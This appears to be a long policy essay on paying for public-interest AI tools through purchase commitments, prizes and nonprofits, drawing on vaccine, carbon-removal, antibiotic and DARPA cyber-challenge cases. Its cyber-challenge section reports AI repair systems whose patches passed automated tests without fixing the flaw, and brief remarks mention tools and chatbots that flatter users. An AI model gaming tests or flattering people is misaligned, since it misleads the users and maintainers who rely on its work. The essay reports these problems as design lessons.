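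Now suppose several governments promise to add $50,000 to the price of each of the first 1,000 devices. The margin on each device rises from $5,000 to $55,000, and the expected total margin rises to $22 million. That makes the project barely worth attempting, although investors who had to wait several years for their money would want more than the $2 million left over. The governments pay $50 million if the device works and nothing if it doesn't, so the promise costs them $20 million on average.

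A promise can cost the funder as much as a grant. A grant of $18 million would bring the start-up to break-even, and so would a top-up of $45,000 per device, which also costs $18 million on average. A promise works better when the funder knows less than the company about the company's chances. A start-up that privately puts its chances at 4% might gladly accept a grant, but it would not spend $20 million of its own in the hope of a top-up. But even a start-up with excellent chances has to find the $20 million first.

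The promise must also be binding and made before the research starts. Once the start-up has spent the $20 million, it is better off selling devices at $6,000 than not selling them at all, and buyers who know this can push the price down. A company that expects this may never start the research. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) use a formal model in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* to show how a subsidy fixed in advance can solve it.

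Two other features come from the original proposal for vaccines, which *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) summarises. The company receives the top-up only if it keeps its price close to the cost of production, so it can't take the subsidy and then charge more than most buyers can afford. Buyers also pay part of the price themselves, which tests demand. If data-centre owners don't want the device even at $10,000, the governments owe nothing, however well it meets the specification.

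A funder must also decide how many companies to support. Suppose a second start-up enters with its own 40% chance of success, and the two would split the sales if both succeeded. Each company's expected margin falls to $17.6 million, so neither can expect to recover its $20 million. A top-up of $57,500 could let both break even, and the chance of at least one working device would rise from 40% to 64%. The governments' average bill would rise from $20 million to about $37 million.

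### The pneumococcal vaccine

The first large-scale advance market commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The World Health Organization estimated in 2007 that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. That year, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to the scheme. Gavi, an international organisation that helps poor countries obtain vaccines, oversaw it from its launch in 2009.

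Companies competed for ten-year contracts to supply vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. Each company's share of the $1.5 billion fund depended on how much it promised to produce. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year secured 15% of the fund, or $225 million, which it received as an extra payment on its first doses.

The link to production capacity matters because a simple payment per dose gives a lone supplier little reason to build a large factory. With a small factory, the supplier would still collect the whole fund eventually, but children would go without the vaccine in the meantime.

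In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, and both later expanded their commitments. By 2016 they were supplying more than 160 million doses a year, and 60 of the 73 eligible countries had received the vaccine. In 2019 a cheaper vaccine from the Serum Institute of India also qualified.

Kremer and colleagues report that the vaccines reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. At the initial prices, the vaccine cost about $83 for each year of healthy life it saved, which is very cheap by the usual standards. But these figures include any benefit the vaccine would have had without the promise to buy it, so they don't measure the effect of the promise itself.

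To estimate that part, they compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi paid for both over a similar period but made no advance commitment for the rotavirus vaccine. In the countries Gavi supports, pneumococcal vaccine coverage caught up with the worldwide rate almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccine coverage did. If it had caught up only as fast as rotavirus coverage, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

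This is useful evidence, but it compares only two vaccines. One company's factory problems or one large country's decision could account for much of a five-year gap. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell when the vaccines would have arrived without the commitment, or what they would have cost. All three researchers sat on the expert group that helped design the scheme. *Unjournal Evals*, which summarises outside reviews of their paper, recommends further checks on how much the estimates depend on their assumptions.

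A bigger problem with applying this example to neglected AI tools is that the vaccines were nearly finished when the donors made their promise. Rich countries already had a pneumococcal vaccine, and versions covering the strains common in poor countries were in late clinical trials. The scheme therefore provides some evidence about whether a promise gets factories built and products delivered, but very little about whether it gets something invented.

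Kremer and colleagues think that promises to buy products further from completion might do more good, but that funders have political reasons to choose nearly finished ones. A company with a product in late trials has a strong reason to lobby for a commitment, while researchers with an early idea have little to lobby with. Politicians may also see little point in a promise that brings results after they leave office. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several commitments together, so that those that succeed quickly help win support for the slower ones.

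Critics of the scheme complained that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. At least one company would probably have accepted less, because both stayed when the price fell to $2.90. But offering too little can be a much worse mistake than offering too much. The case for paying generously depends on how much good the money could do elsewhere. If the donors could otherwise have bought a year of healthy life for $1,638, offering $2 would have been better only if the risk of the companies refusing was below 1.5%. If they could have bought one for $150, they could have accepted a risk of up to 25%.

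### Carbon removal

Frontier, a group of companies that buys carbon removal, tests the idea on less mature technology. Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it for a very long time. Everyone benefits from a slightly cooler planet, so hardly any customer has a selfish reason to pay for carbon removal.

Frontier began in 2022 with a plan to spend about $1 billion on carbon removal by 2030. It added $915 million in June 2026, bringing the total to $1.8 billion, according to its *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026). The buyers include Stripe, Google, Shopify and Anthropic, so at least two AI developers already take part in an advance market commitment, though not for AI tools.

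| Frontier by October 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pledged | $1.8 billion |
| Contracted | $679 million for 1,835,427 tons |
| Delivered | 91,837 tons |

These figures, from Frontier's *Progress* and the June announcement, work out to an average price of about $370 a ton. Suppliers have delivered 5% of the tons under contract, and more than two-thirds of those deliveries came after November 2025. Slow delivery is normal for plants that take years to build, but Frontier warns that some of the carbon removal may never happen.

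Frontier's promise is looser than the one for vaccines. Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* explains that the group doesn't know in advance how many tons it will buy or at what price, and that it negotiates with each supplier. Its larger deals, worth roughly $10 million to $50 million, pay only for carbon that suppliers remove. It also gives early-stage teams about $250,000 to $1.5 million, mostly before they deliver anything, because a team with no money can't wait to be paid on delivery. The programme therefore combines pull funding with some push funding.

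Frontier reports that the carbon removal field has grown from about a dozen companies in 2022 to hundreds. Frontier's own purchases can explain only part of that growth. CNA's *科技巨頭押寶碳移除 Frontier聯盟加碼注資* (2026) reports that Microsoft has bought about 37 million tons, which is about 20 times as much as Frontier and about 75% of all removal by engineered methods. In 2026 Microsoft told some suppliers it would pause further purchases, because it may already have bought enough to meet its climate target.

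A start-up that built a plant expecting more orders from Microsoft now has a serious problem. A start-up with a signed Frontier contract has a more dependable buyer, but only until the contract ends. Frontier now wants every new deal to have a clear prospect of later demand from regulation or government purchasing. Its new contracts will last eight to ten years, which gives governments time to pass the necessary laws but doesn't oblige them to.

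### Paying for antibiotics that doctors rarely use

Hospitals try to keep a new antibiotic in reserve because bacteria become resistant to drugs that doctors use often. This is good for patients, but it keeps sales low. A company that earns money on each pill has a reason to encourage the use that would eventually make its drug ineffective.

Britain has tried paying for access instead. In July 2022 the health service in England began paying a fixed annual fee for each of two antibiotics, however much hospitals used. NICE, the public body that assesses whether treatments are worth their cost, explains in *A new model for evaluating and purchasing antimicrobials in the UK* that the fee depended mainly on the drug's value to the health service. According to National Health Executive's *NHS set to expand pioneering pharma agreement*, later plans allowed the fee to rise from £10 million to £20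 million a year for drugs of particularly good value.

Health officials then designed a scheme for the whole United Kingdom. The Pharmaceutical Journal reports that England pays £10 million a year for "priority" antibiotics and £5 million for "important" ones, with smaller amounts from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Contracts run for three years, and the health service can extend them by up to 13 more. It forecasts spending up to £1.6 billion on the first group of drugs over the 16 years.

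The payments may still be too small to get new antibiotics developed. If an antibiotic costs £1 billion to develop, including the cost of failures, then £10 million a year for 16 years covers 16% of that. Other countries would have to pay for the rest. Some respondents to a public consultation on the pilot doubted that the money would encourage much more research, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal.

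The scheme is also late. NHS England's tender notice planned for contracts to begin on 1 April 2026. In June 2026 a health minister told Parliament that the awards would probably come in November and the contracts would start in the first quarter of 2027 (Hodgson 2026, *Antimicrobials*). In December the plan was still to start in 2027 (Marshall 2026, *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027*). A large drug company can absorb a delay of nine months or more, but a start-up with six months of cash would run out of money.

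### The AI Cyber Challenge

Prizes and purchase commitments both pay for results, but a prize normally pays once, for solving a problem, while a purchase commitment pays each time somebody buys the product. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, offered $29.5 million in prizes (DARPA, 2024) for AI systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help.

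Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. The prize money averaged about $700,000 per entrant, so a team that cared only about money would have had to spend cautiously. But many teams had other reasons to enter. University researchers could publish their methods, and security companies could advertise their skill.

The organisers inserted flaws into real programs, and the seven finalists had to find and repair them. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% and repaired 25%. The average cost was about $152 per task. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

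The teams also found real flaws that nobody had inserted. DARPA counted 18, while *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the competition's records, counted 25. The finalists had to publish their systems to accept a prize, so DARPA's money produced seven systems that anyone could use, including those that lost.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the prize. AI models improved quickly between the semifinal and the final, and the teams would probably have done better even without a larger prize. Only eight months after the final, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which was stronger than the teams' systems.

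### How the scoring changed what teams built

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge awarded up to six points for a correct repair but no more than two for proof that a flaw existed, because a repair saves a software maintainer far more work. Teams earned fewer points the longer they took, and lost part of their score if they submitted many wrong answers. The security company Theori finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, and would have taken second place without the penalty for wrong answers.

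The organisers also had to change the rules between rounds. In the semifinal, a system could get credit for a repair only if it had also proved that the flaw existed, which hurt teams that were good at repairing flaws but weak at finding them. In the final, they tested every repair against all the teams' proofs.

Even these careful rules could not ensure good repairs. Zhang and colleagues ran two other AI repair tools on the inserted flaws, then had experts check the repairs that had passed every automatic test. The experts rejected 38% of the repairs from one tool and 46% from the other. The two leading teams in the final did better, but 16% and 21% of their repairs were still wrong.

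Some of the mistakes show how a product can satisfy a test without doing its job. When a program was stuck in an endless loop, a common wrong repair was to limit the number of repetitions and leave the cause in place. Another repair stopped an image program from crashing but made it draw the wrong colours at the edges. An AI system that keeps trying until the automatic tests pass will sometimes produce a repair that only passes the tests, even if nobody intended to cheat.

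The contest also rewarded systems more for finding and repairing flaws than for being easy to adopt. The finalists ran their systems on large cloud clusters, with budgets of hundreds of dollars for each program they examined. A volunteer maintainer needs something cheap that runs on one computer. DARPA added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that got their systems into real software, far less than the $29.5 million for the competition itself.

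### Prizes for AI verification

In its report on automated AI research, IFP proposes two kinds of prize for verification technology. Donors could fund the prizes, and CAISI, the US government's AI evaluation office, could lead the competitions. A 2010 law already allows federal agencies to run prize competitions with private funds.

The organisers of the simple prizes would specify a problem and pay whoever solved it, without providing money or equipment beforehand. One possible problem is to work out from a data centre's power use and temperature whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one. IFP suspects that this is easy when nobody is hiding anything, so it wants the prizes to reward methods that still work when the operator tries to disguise the activity.

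A prize could also reward faster cryptographic proofs. A company could use such a proof to show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model, but today's methods are far too slow for the largest systems. The ZPrize competitions, which companies in the industry funded, are an encouraging precedent. They paid out more than $4 million for faster proofs of this general kind. The average gains ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and the best result in one category was 150 times faster. All the entries are open source.

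IFP's second idea is a contest in which teams try to deceive one another. National AI institutes, companies and other groups would submit designs for verification systems, and judges would choose the best. Each winning team would receive a small cluster of AI chips and a research budget. The teams would then sign mock agreements, for example to run existing models but not train new ones, and check whether the others kept them. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught and for proving that another team had broken one.

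This contest would cost far more than the simple prizes, mainly because of the hardware. Much of the spending would be push funding, since the teams would receive chips and money before achieving anything. But the organisers would not need to think of every possible trick in advance, because the teams would have a reason to find them.

IFP acknowledges that such a contest could not match the skill of a major intelligence service. The contest also could not safely test some of the most effective methods of attack, such as blackmailing an employee. IFP wants experts to look on paper for the weaknesses the contest would miss before it begins.

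### What a promise needs in order to work

The data-centre device is an example of how an advance promise to buy can go wrong. The table starts from the version with a $50,000 top-up and changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | Margin if it succeeds | Chance of success | Expected margin | Development cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as promised | $55 million | 40% | $22 million | $20 million |
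| The company sees a 30% risk that the funder won't pay the top-up | $40 million on average | 40% | $16 million | $20 million |
| Half the buyers have switched to something better | $27.5 million | 40% | $11 million | $20 million |
| The company builds an imitation that merely passes the test | $55 million | 90% | $49.5 million | $2 million |

The company has to believe the funder will pay. A perceived 30% chance of not being paid is enough to make the honest project a bad investment. A government can reduce this doubt by setting the money aside in a separate fund or signing a contract that a court would enforce. Either would reduce it much more than a minister's speech about future demand.

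The product must also stay useful until the company has sold enough of it. This was a fairly safe assumption for a pneumococcal vaccine, because children will need protection from the disease for decades, but it is much less safe for AI software, which a new general-purpose model can replace within months.

The greatest danger may be a specification that is too easy to satisfy. In the last row, an imitation that costs $2 million earns an expected profit of $47.5 million, while the real device earns an expected profit of $2 million. A generous top-up makes this worse because it raises the reward for passing the test, whether or not the product works.

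Requiring buyers to pay $10,000 of their own money gives them some reason to refuse a useless device. But a seller who receives a $50,000 top-up on each device could secretly refund the buyer's $10,000. And buyers who need a device only to satisfy a regulator may not care whether it works.

Companies can also influence the specification before anyone builds anything. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies may lobby for technical requirements that their own product meets and their rivals' don't. A funder could reduce this risk by having several groups design competing commitments and financing the best one. The funder would still need advisers who understand the technology and don't work for the companies that stand to gain.

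### A forecasting tool

None of the purchase commitments described above pays for an epistemic or coordination tool. IFP's plan comes closest, but it offers prizes and research money, not guaranteed sales. A funder can still use the three conditions to judge where a new purchase commitment would make sense.

A foundation could promise to pay for accurate public forecasts of disease outbreaks and armed conflicts. Such a promise looks easy to specify, because everyone can eventually compare a forecast with what happened. The foundation would have to choose the questions itself, or companies would answer only the easy ones. It would also have to collect the forecasts before showing anyone the prediction-market odds, or a company could copy the odds and charge for them.

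Luck is a harder problem, because if 1,000 programs guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, on average about one will get all ten right. A single prize for the best score also encourages exaggeration. Suppose a company believes each of ten events has a 60% chance. Honest forecasts will earn it a respectable score but probably not first place among hundreds of competitors. If it reports 99% for all ten, it will usually do badly, but it will win if all ten events happen. The foundation could avoid both problems by asking hundreds of questions and paying every forecaster according to its accuracy.

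The questions that matter most for human survival would remain untestable, like the rival war forecasts in the earlier example. The foundation would have to pay for accuracy on ordinary questions and hope that the skill carried over to the untestable ones.

A promise to buy forecasting software would also be risky because general models catch up so quickly. The foundation would do better to buy published forecasts one year at a time, from whichever company or model was most accurate at the time. It could also require a ministry or health agency to pay a tenth of the price. If no agency would pay even that, the foundation would learn, without spending much, that officials had reasons other than accuracy for not using forecasts.

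### A verification device

A verification device suits an advance commitment better in some ways, because it is a physical product and factories may need time to produce enough of them, as they did with the pneumococcal vaccine. A funder could copy the pneumococcal scheme by linking each company's share of the money to the number of devices it could deliver within, say, six months of a treaty.

The test could also be demanding. For example, the device might have to detect at least 190 of 200 forbidden training runs that a team of attackers carries out in secret. The buyer would also have to limit false alarms, or a company could pass by building a device that raised the alarm every day.

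But the attackers in the test may not resemble the ones the device will eventually face. If the funder publishes a list of attacks, companies will design their devices to stop those and may neglect others. IFP's adversarial contest would help, because a team could win money by finding an unlisted attack. A funder could hold a new round every year and make part of each company's payment depend on the result.

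Yearly payments would also suit a product that countries might keep ready for a treaty that never comes. The maker would earn almost nothing for years if it were paid by use, as with an antibiotic held in reserve. Instead of paying $50,000 on delivery, the funder could pay $10,000 a year for five years for each device that still passed the latest tests. This would give the company a reason to keep updating the device as chips changed. However, the company would wait longer for its money and might need a larger total to compensate.

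Who pays is a more sensitive question for verification than for vaccines. If the American government paid for the device and designed the test, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect a hidden weakness, since American intelligence would benefit from one. IFP recognises that American involvement could reduce foreign confidence, but gives priority to speed. If speed matters less, each government could appoint a team of attackers, and the device would have to survive both.

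### A deliberation tool

A deliberation tool is the hardest of the three to specify. A city wants residents to understand one another better and to reach decisions that most of them can accept. No automatic test can measure those outcomes well, and a tool can easily score well on the obvious substitutes without achieving either.

If a foundation promises $20 for every resident who completes an online discussion, a company could offer $5 gift cards to people who click through the pages without reading them, and keep most of the other $15. If the foundation pays only when 70% of participants support the final statement, a company could design its software to produce a statement that the city should have "good homes in pleasant neighbourhoods". Almost everyone would agree, and the council would learn nothing about where to build. A company could also raise agreement by making the discussion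 unpleasant for people who disagree, so that they leave before the vote.

Measures of satisfaction have a similar weakness, since participants may prefer software that praises their comments to software that shows them a good objection. Each new rule would block one trick, but a company with a large payment at stake would look for another. The funder would have to keep employing people to read the discussions and judge their quality. A promise would then lose much of its advantage, because companies could no longer tell beforehand what would earn the money.

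The foundation could rely on cities' willingness to pay instead of writing a detailed specification. It could match whatever a city spent on a deliberation tool, but only from the second year, after officials and residents had used it. A company could not collect by inflating its numbers unless the city also chose to renew. This would favour tools that cities found useful and add to the small budgets that make cities unattractive customers. It would work badly if a council mainly wanted evidence of public support for a plan it had already chosen, because the council might then renew the tool that was best at hiding disagreement.

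## Do nonprofit builders produce tools that last?

Software builders make many small decisions that users never hear about, such as which answer comes first or how confidently the program states a doubtful claim. Forethought argues that builders' incentives affect these decisions, along with larger ones about access and price. A tool is less likely to serve its builder at the users' expense if the builder does not depend on engagement, profit or political influence.

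The harm doesn't require bad intentions. Suppose advertising pays for the hypothetical claim-checker, and its owner adopts 200 small changes in a year. Each one makes readers stay 0.5% longer but leaves one more reader in a thousand with a false impression. Each change looks harmless by itself, but together they make readers stay 2.7 times as long and mislead one reader in five.

Bargaining tools raise the same worry. The vendor of a supposedly neutral negotiation system might earn $1 million a year from one retailer and nothing from the 10,000 suppliers on the other side. If a default setting slightly favours the retailer, the suppliers probably won't notice, and the vendor has little reason to change it.

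Nonprofits have no shareholders, but their funders also shape what they build. A foundation that asks for participant numbers rewards the builder of a deliberation tool for attracting people, whether or not the participants understood one another. A nonprofit builder is therefore safer than a commercial one only if its funders care about how the tool affects its users.

Forethought also admits that organisations with good incentives rarely have much money. Their lack of money will matter more if AI systems take over development and whoever can buy the most computing power gets the best tools.

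### Grants, incubators and companies with a charter

The simplest support is a grant for one project. *Request for Proposals*, a call from a philanthropic funder's forecasting team, offered $100,000 to $1 million for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning. Projects could last six months to two years. That is long enough to build a product, but a builder who succeeds will need new money just as people begin to rely on the product.

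An incubator helps people who do not yet have an organisation. It gives them a few months' income, advice and introductions to funders, and then expects them to find their own support.

A focused research organisation is larger and usually runs for about five years on tens of millions of dollars. It suits work that is too big for a university laboratory and too unprofitable for a start-up. Convergent Research, an American nonprofit, has helped launch several. One maintains Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that computers can check. Another, E11 Bio, is making it much cheaper to map the wiring of brains, according to IFP.

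IFP's plan to rewrite open-source code in Rust proposed an organisation of this kind. Its author, Herbie Bradley, has since won grants from IFP and other donors to explore founding a nonprofit that would remove memory errors from open-source code and critical infrastructure. This is progress, but the grants are only for exploring the idea, and the plan called for $100 million.

A focused research organisation's fixed term keeps the team on task, but someone else must maintain the result after the term ends. A finished dataset needs little more than storage, while software needs repairs for as long as people use it. An organisation that builds software therefore has to find someone to maintain it permanently before the money runs out.

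Founders can also set up a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter names a public purpose. Delaware, where many American companies register, requires directors of these companies to balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests. This protects directors who turn down a profitable but harmful feature. But only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so the charter does little for users if the directors add the feature.

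### Twelve weeks in San Francisco

The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* announced an incubator for epistemic and coordination tools. The incubator ran for 12 weeks, from 14 July to 3 October 2025, and paid each fellow $25,000 to $50,000. Fellows could use a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area to write plans and build prototypes. At the end, they would present their work to possible funders, including the foundation, which said it might support some projects for longer or help turn them into new organisations.

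The 12-week fellowship is a cheap way to try many ideas. Stipends of $37,500 for twenty fellows would total $750,000, less than the largest single grant in the forecasting call. But 12 weeks is too short to learn whether a ministry will still be using a tool a year later.

One product reached the public almost immediately. Young, one of the fellows, helped build an early AI writer for Community Notes and reports that it produced the first AI-written note that X's volunteers approved for display. According to Indicator, eight anonymous AI accounts wrote half of all visible notes in May 2026, so it is hard to say how much of their output traces back to the fellowship.

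Somebody also has to keep paying to run such bots. The Poynter Institute's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* follows one note-writing bot and asks readers for donations because "tokens are expensive". Tokens are the units of text that AI companies charge for. A hobbyist may be willing to pay this bill for a year, but a nonprofit that runs a bot every day has to keep raising the money.

Other projects continued too. A reader who asked about the fellowship in the comments on a Forethought article was told that several of the 2025 projects were still going, some with the foundation's support, and that the foundation had not decided whether to run another round. Another reader was referred to Deep Future, a project on AI-assisted scenario planning.

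This is a respectable result for a first round, but continued support from the original funder is weak evidence that a tool will last. A new donor, a paying customer or a growing group of regular users would be better evidence, because none of them has a stake in showing that the fellowship worked.

### Elicit

Elicit shows what can happen when a nonprofit tool finds customers. It began at Ought, a donation-funded nonprofit in San Francisco that studied how AI could help people reason. In 2020 Elicit was mainly a tool for making and sharing forecasts. Over the next two years it became today's assistant for reading scientific papers.

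In September 2023 Elicit left Ought and became a public benefit corporation, with $9 million from investors. By then roughly 200,000 people used it each month. It raised another $22 million in early 2025. Unlike a nonprofit, a company can give engineers shares and raise money against future sales.

Donors funded Elicit until it was clear what the product should be, and customers and investors took over once it saved scientists' time. This is close to ideal for a funder, since the tool has survived and no longer needs grants. The handover worked because literature search has private buyers. Public forecasting, where Elicit started, still depends largely on donors.

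Elicit now faces the pressures that Forethought worries about. A drug company may pay more for a fast review than for one that lists every reason to doubt the result. But the company's scientists can check the cited papers, and a tool that misquoted those papers would lose them as customers, so the commercial incentive mostly matches the public interest. The match would be weaker for a product whose users never look at the sources.

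### Polis

Polis, a deliberation tool that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements, dates from 2014. Since 2018 it has belonged to a nonprofit, The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains the code, runs the main website and helps governments and researchers use the tool.

Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, reports from filings for 2022 that more than 250,000 people had taken part in Polis discussions. The 2024 tax filing, reproduced by Siviq, lists more than 600,000 participants and 15.8 million votes, but the organisation's finances were much less steady than this growth.

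| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $400,000 | $353,000 | $713,000 |
| 2023 | $64,000 | $537,000 | $241,000 |
| 2024 | $2,383,000 | $549,000 | $2,075,000 |

In 2023 the nonprofit behind Polis spent eight times what it took in. It entered 2024 with enough money to last a little over five months, while more people were using Polis than ever. Donors then gave almost $2.4 million, which left it with enough to cover nearly four years of spending.

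Users' payments had little to do with either the crisis or the rescue. From 2020 to 2024, fees for services made up at most 7% of the organisation's income, and in 2024 it reported none. If the two participant counts are right, it spent $1.1 million while gaining about 350,000 participants, or about $3 per new participant. Charging each of them $3 would have covered that spending, but many residents will not pay to tell their council what they think.

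In 2024 the organisation spent $21,000 on information technology, 4% of its budget, and most of the rest on staff and contractors. If every donor left, a few volunteers could probably keep a basic version online, but they could not replace the staff who fix the code, train organisers and help a city use the results.

Polis can also attract many participants in one place. In early 2025, after a pilot with Google's Jigsaw, 7,890 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, submitted 3,940 ideas over 33 days and cast more than a million votes, or about 130 each.

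### Let's Encrypt

ISRG, the nonprofit that produced the safer version of sudo, also runs a better-known success, Let's Encrypt. A certificate is a small file that proves a website's identity to a visitor's browser and lets the two encrypt what they send each other. Before Let's Encrypt opened in 2015, most website owners had to buy a certificate and install it by hand, so many did without. Let's Encrypt issues certificates for free, and a program on the website's server requests and renews them automatically.

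In June 2017 ISRG served about 46 million websites with 11 staff and a yearly budget of $2.61 million. By February 2020 it served about 192 million with 13 staff and $3.35 million. The cost per website fell from almost 6 cents to less than 2 cents.

Over the same period, the share of web pages that loaded with encryption rose from 58% to 81%. Let's Encrypt was not the only cause, because Google's Chrome browser began to label unencrypted pages "not secure" in 2018. But the warning would have been much harder on small websites if they had still had to pay for a certificate.

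The builder's incentives show in the design. A company that sells certificates earns more when customers buy an expensive type, and it can use each renewal to sell them something else. ISRG wanted renewal to happen without anyone noticing. In 2025 it also stopped emailing reminders to website owners, partly so that it would no longer have to keep millions of addresses that a company would have seen as sales prospects.

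ISRG solved its funding problem by finding sponsors that had their own reasons to pay. Mozilla, Cisco and Akamai backed it from the start. Browser makers and network companies do better business when people trust the web. The whole service also cost less than a large technology company spends on a small engineering team. If 50 sponsors had split the 2020 budget equally, each would have paid $67,000. Free riding is easier to overcome when each share is so small that a company hardly cares whether its competitors pay theirs.

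A public claim-checker could not easily copy this, because the companies rich enough to sponsor it would include some whose statements it checked. Its verdicts would also be more open to dispute than a certificate, which engineers can test and no political party objects to. A verification device for AI chips is somewhere in between, since engineers can test it but rival governments may still distrust its sponsors.

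### Why some civic tools survive

Elicit, Polis and Let's Encrypt are famous partly because they survived, so we can infer little from them about a new nonprofit's chances. Many civic-technology projects closed when their first grant ended. Comparing tools that succeeded with tools that failed under similar organizations is more useful.

The British nonprofit mySociety built PledgeBank and FixMyStreet. PledgeBank, a simple coordination tool that opened in 2005, let people promise to do something, such as cleaning up a park, if a certain number of others joined them. mySociety closed it in 2015. FixMyStreet, which began in 2007, sends reports of potholes and broken street lamps to the right council and is still running.

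mySociety had the skill to build both FixMyStreet and PledgeBank, but only FixMyStreet did work that somebody already had to do. Councils receive reports of potholes with or without it, and they save staff time if the reports arrive in the right format. mySociety sells them a version that connects to their own systems. No institution was responsible for helping strangers make conditional promises, so nobody had a budget for PledgeBank.

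Frequent use also helps a tool last, because users soon notice if it fails. Every Let's Encrypt certificate expires within months, so a failure of the service would soon affect millions of websites. A city may go three years between large consultations, and if the deliberation tool it used closes in the meantime, the city may find out only when it next looks for it.

When a tool's code is open, another group can keep it running. All Our Ideas, which asks people to choose between pairs of suggestions, came out of academic research funded partly by public grants. An Icelandic nonprofit now hosts a version, and people were still starting new votes on it in 2026. All Our Ideas lists votes on German statements about foresight and on what a general computer science degree should teach about AI, along with several rankings of basketball players and one of Marvel projects.

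Survival alone is therefore a poor measure of success. Software costs little to host, so it can outlive its original purpose, and a funder who wants better public decisions needs to know what people use it for. Still, the basketball rankings do no harm, and a tool that stays online is available when a city does want it.

### Depending on a few donors

Polis's narrow escape illustrates the obvious objection to nonprofit builders, which is that a tool with one funder can lose all its funding at once. Suppose one foundation pays for a tool and has an 80% chance of renewing its support each year. The chance that it renews five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A commercial product with a thousand customers can lose 200 of them in a year and keep running on revenue from the rest.

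A nonprofit can reduce the risk by collecting smaller sums from many sponsors, as ISRG does, or by saving when donations are plentiful. With its 2024 reserves, Polis could lose all its donors and still have more than three years to find others. Donors often dislike reserves because the money appears to do nothing, but reserves help keep a tool running for a city that plans to use it for a decade.

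Having several donors is safer than having one only if they decide independently. In a small field, donors tend to read the same reports and know the same advisers, so they may all lose interest at the same time. Income from customers can also disappear suddenly, a risk the fact-checkers faced when Meta supplied a third or more of their income, so a nonprofit with ten donors may be safer than a company with one large client.

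### When users don't pay

When a paying customer leaves, a company loses revenue, so it has to ask why. A nonprofit with free users doesn't have this financial pressure, and its costs may even fall when a user leaves.

*Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) describes a civic association in a small Dutch city that tried Polis once and stopped. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, saw no substantive connection between the statements Polis had identified as points of consensus. Polis does not check whether such statements fit together. The association believed that real consensus needs in-person discussion, and started building its own alternative.

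Connor argues that this is a deeper problem with Polis, which treats agreement as a pattern in votes when it should come from people talking to one another. Connor thinks adding language models would make it worse, because they would produce bland statements that look like agreement. The study is a close reading of public statements by Polis's developers and press coverage. One dissatisfied association can't show how common the complaint is, and Connor found no other public criticism of the same kind.

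The episode still shows how little pressure users can put on a nonprofit. If a hundred associations each stopped after one trial, the nonprofit's total number of participants would keep rising, and its donations might too. A company would soon be in trouble if none of its customers renewed.

Nonprofits can look for the missing information in other ways. Polis's staff interview organisers around the world, and in 2024 they rewrote its interface text after user research. Donors could ask how many organisations came back for a second discussion and why the others didn't. They could also pay part of the budget by matching users' contributions, as in the earlier proposal for cities. Both would give a nonprofit some market discipline while keeping the tool open to people who can't pay.

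Pressure from users also has drawbacks, since many people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. A nonprofit can disappoint these users and keep operating, which is a large part of the reason for having one.

### Would a city trust a nonprofit?

The German officials who consider companies more reliable than nonprofits may have a point. A city that examined Polis's accounts at the end of 2023 would have been right to ask whether anyone would still be there to provide support the following June.

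Many German municipalities do use nonprofit software, however. adhocracy+, a free participation platform from a Berlin nonprofit, lists more than 140 municipalities on its map. This number is self-reported, and it may include towns that ran one small poll as well as those that use the platform every month. Germany has almost 11,000 municipalities, so even 140 regular users would be just over 1% of them. The figure shows that officials will accept a free tool from a nonprofit, but not that they would sign a large contract with one.

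Commercial tools aren't guaranteed to last either. Most venture-backed companies return no more than their investors put in, and a buyer can close a product after acquiring its maker. An official who picks a small company because it looks dependable may be left with software that nobody else is allowed to repair. A city using Polis could at least hire another firm to run the same code, which carries an open licence according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's registry entry, *The Computational Democracy Project*, last evaluated in January 2026.

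A nonprofit can also sell through a company that it owns, as mySociety does with FixMyStreet. Officials then contract with the company as they would with any other supplier, and its profits support the nonprofit. This addresses the doubt about legal form, but it doesn't help a tool that no council has a budget for.

### A larger supply of donations

Public-interest technology has long had less philanthropic support than its use would suggest. *Building with love, and paying for it*, an essay by someone who has worked in both fields, compares it with public-interest media. Both give their work away and struggle for money, but media has foundations with established programmes, while support for technology is "much thinner". Media is itself a low standard for comparison, since most fact-checkers, who work in that field, describe themselves as financially vulnerable.

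Far more money may soon be available. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience, which means preparing society for the risks of AI. At the time, the foundation held about 26% of the company, worth around $130 billion.

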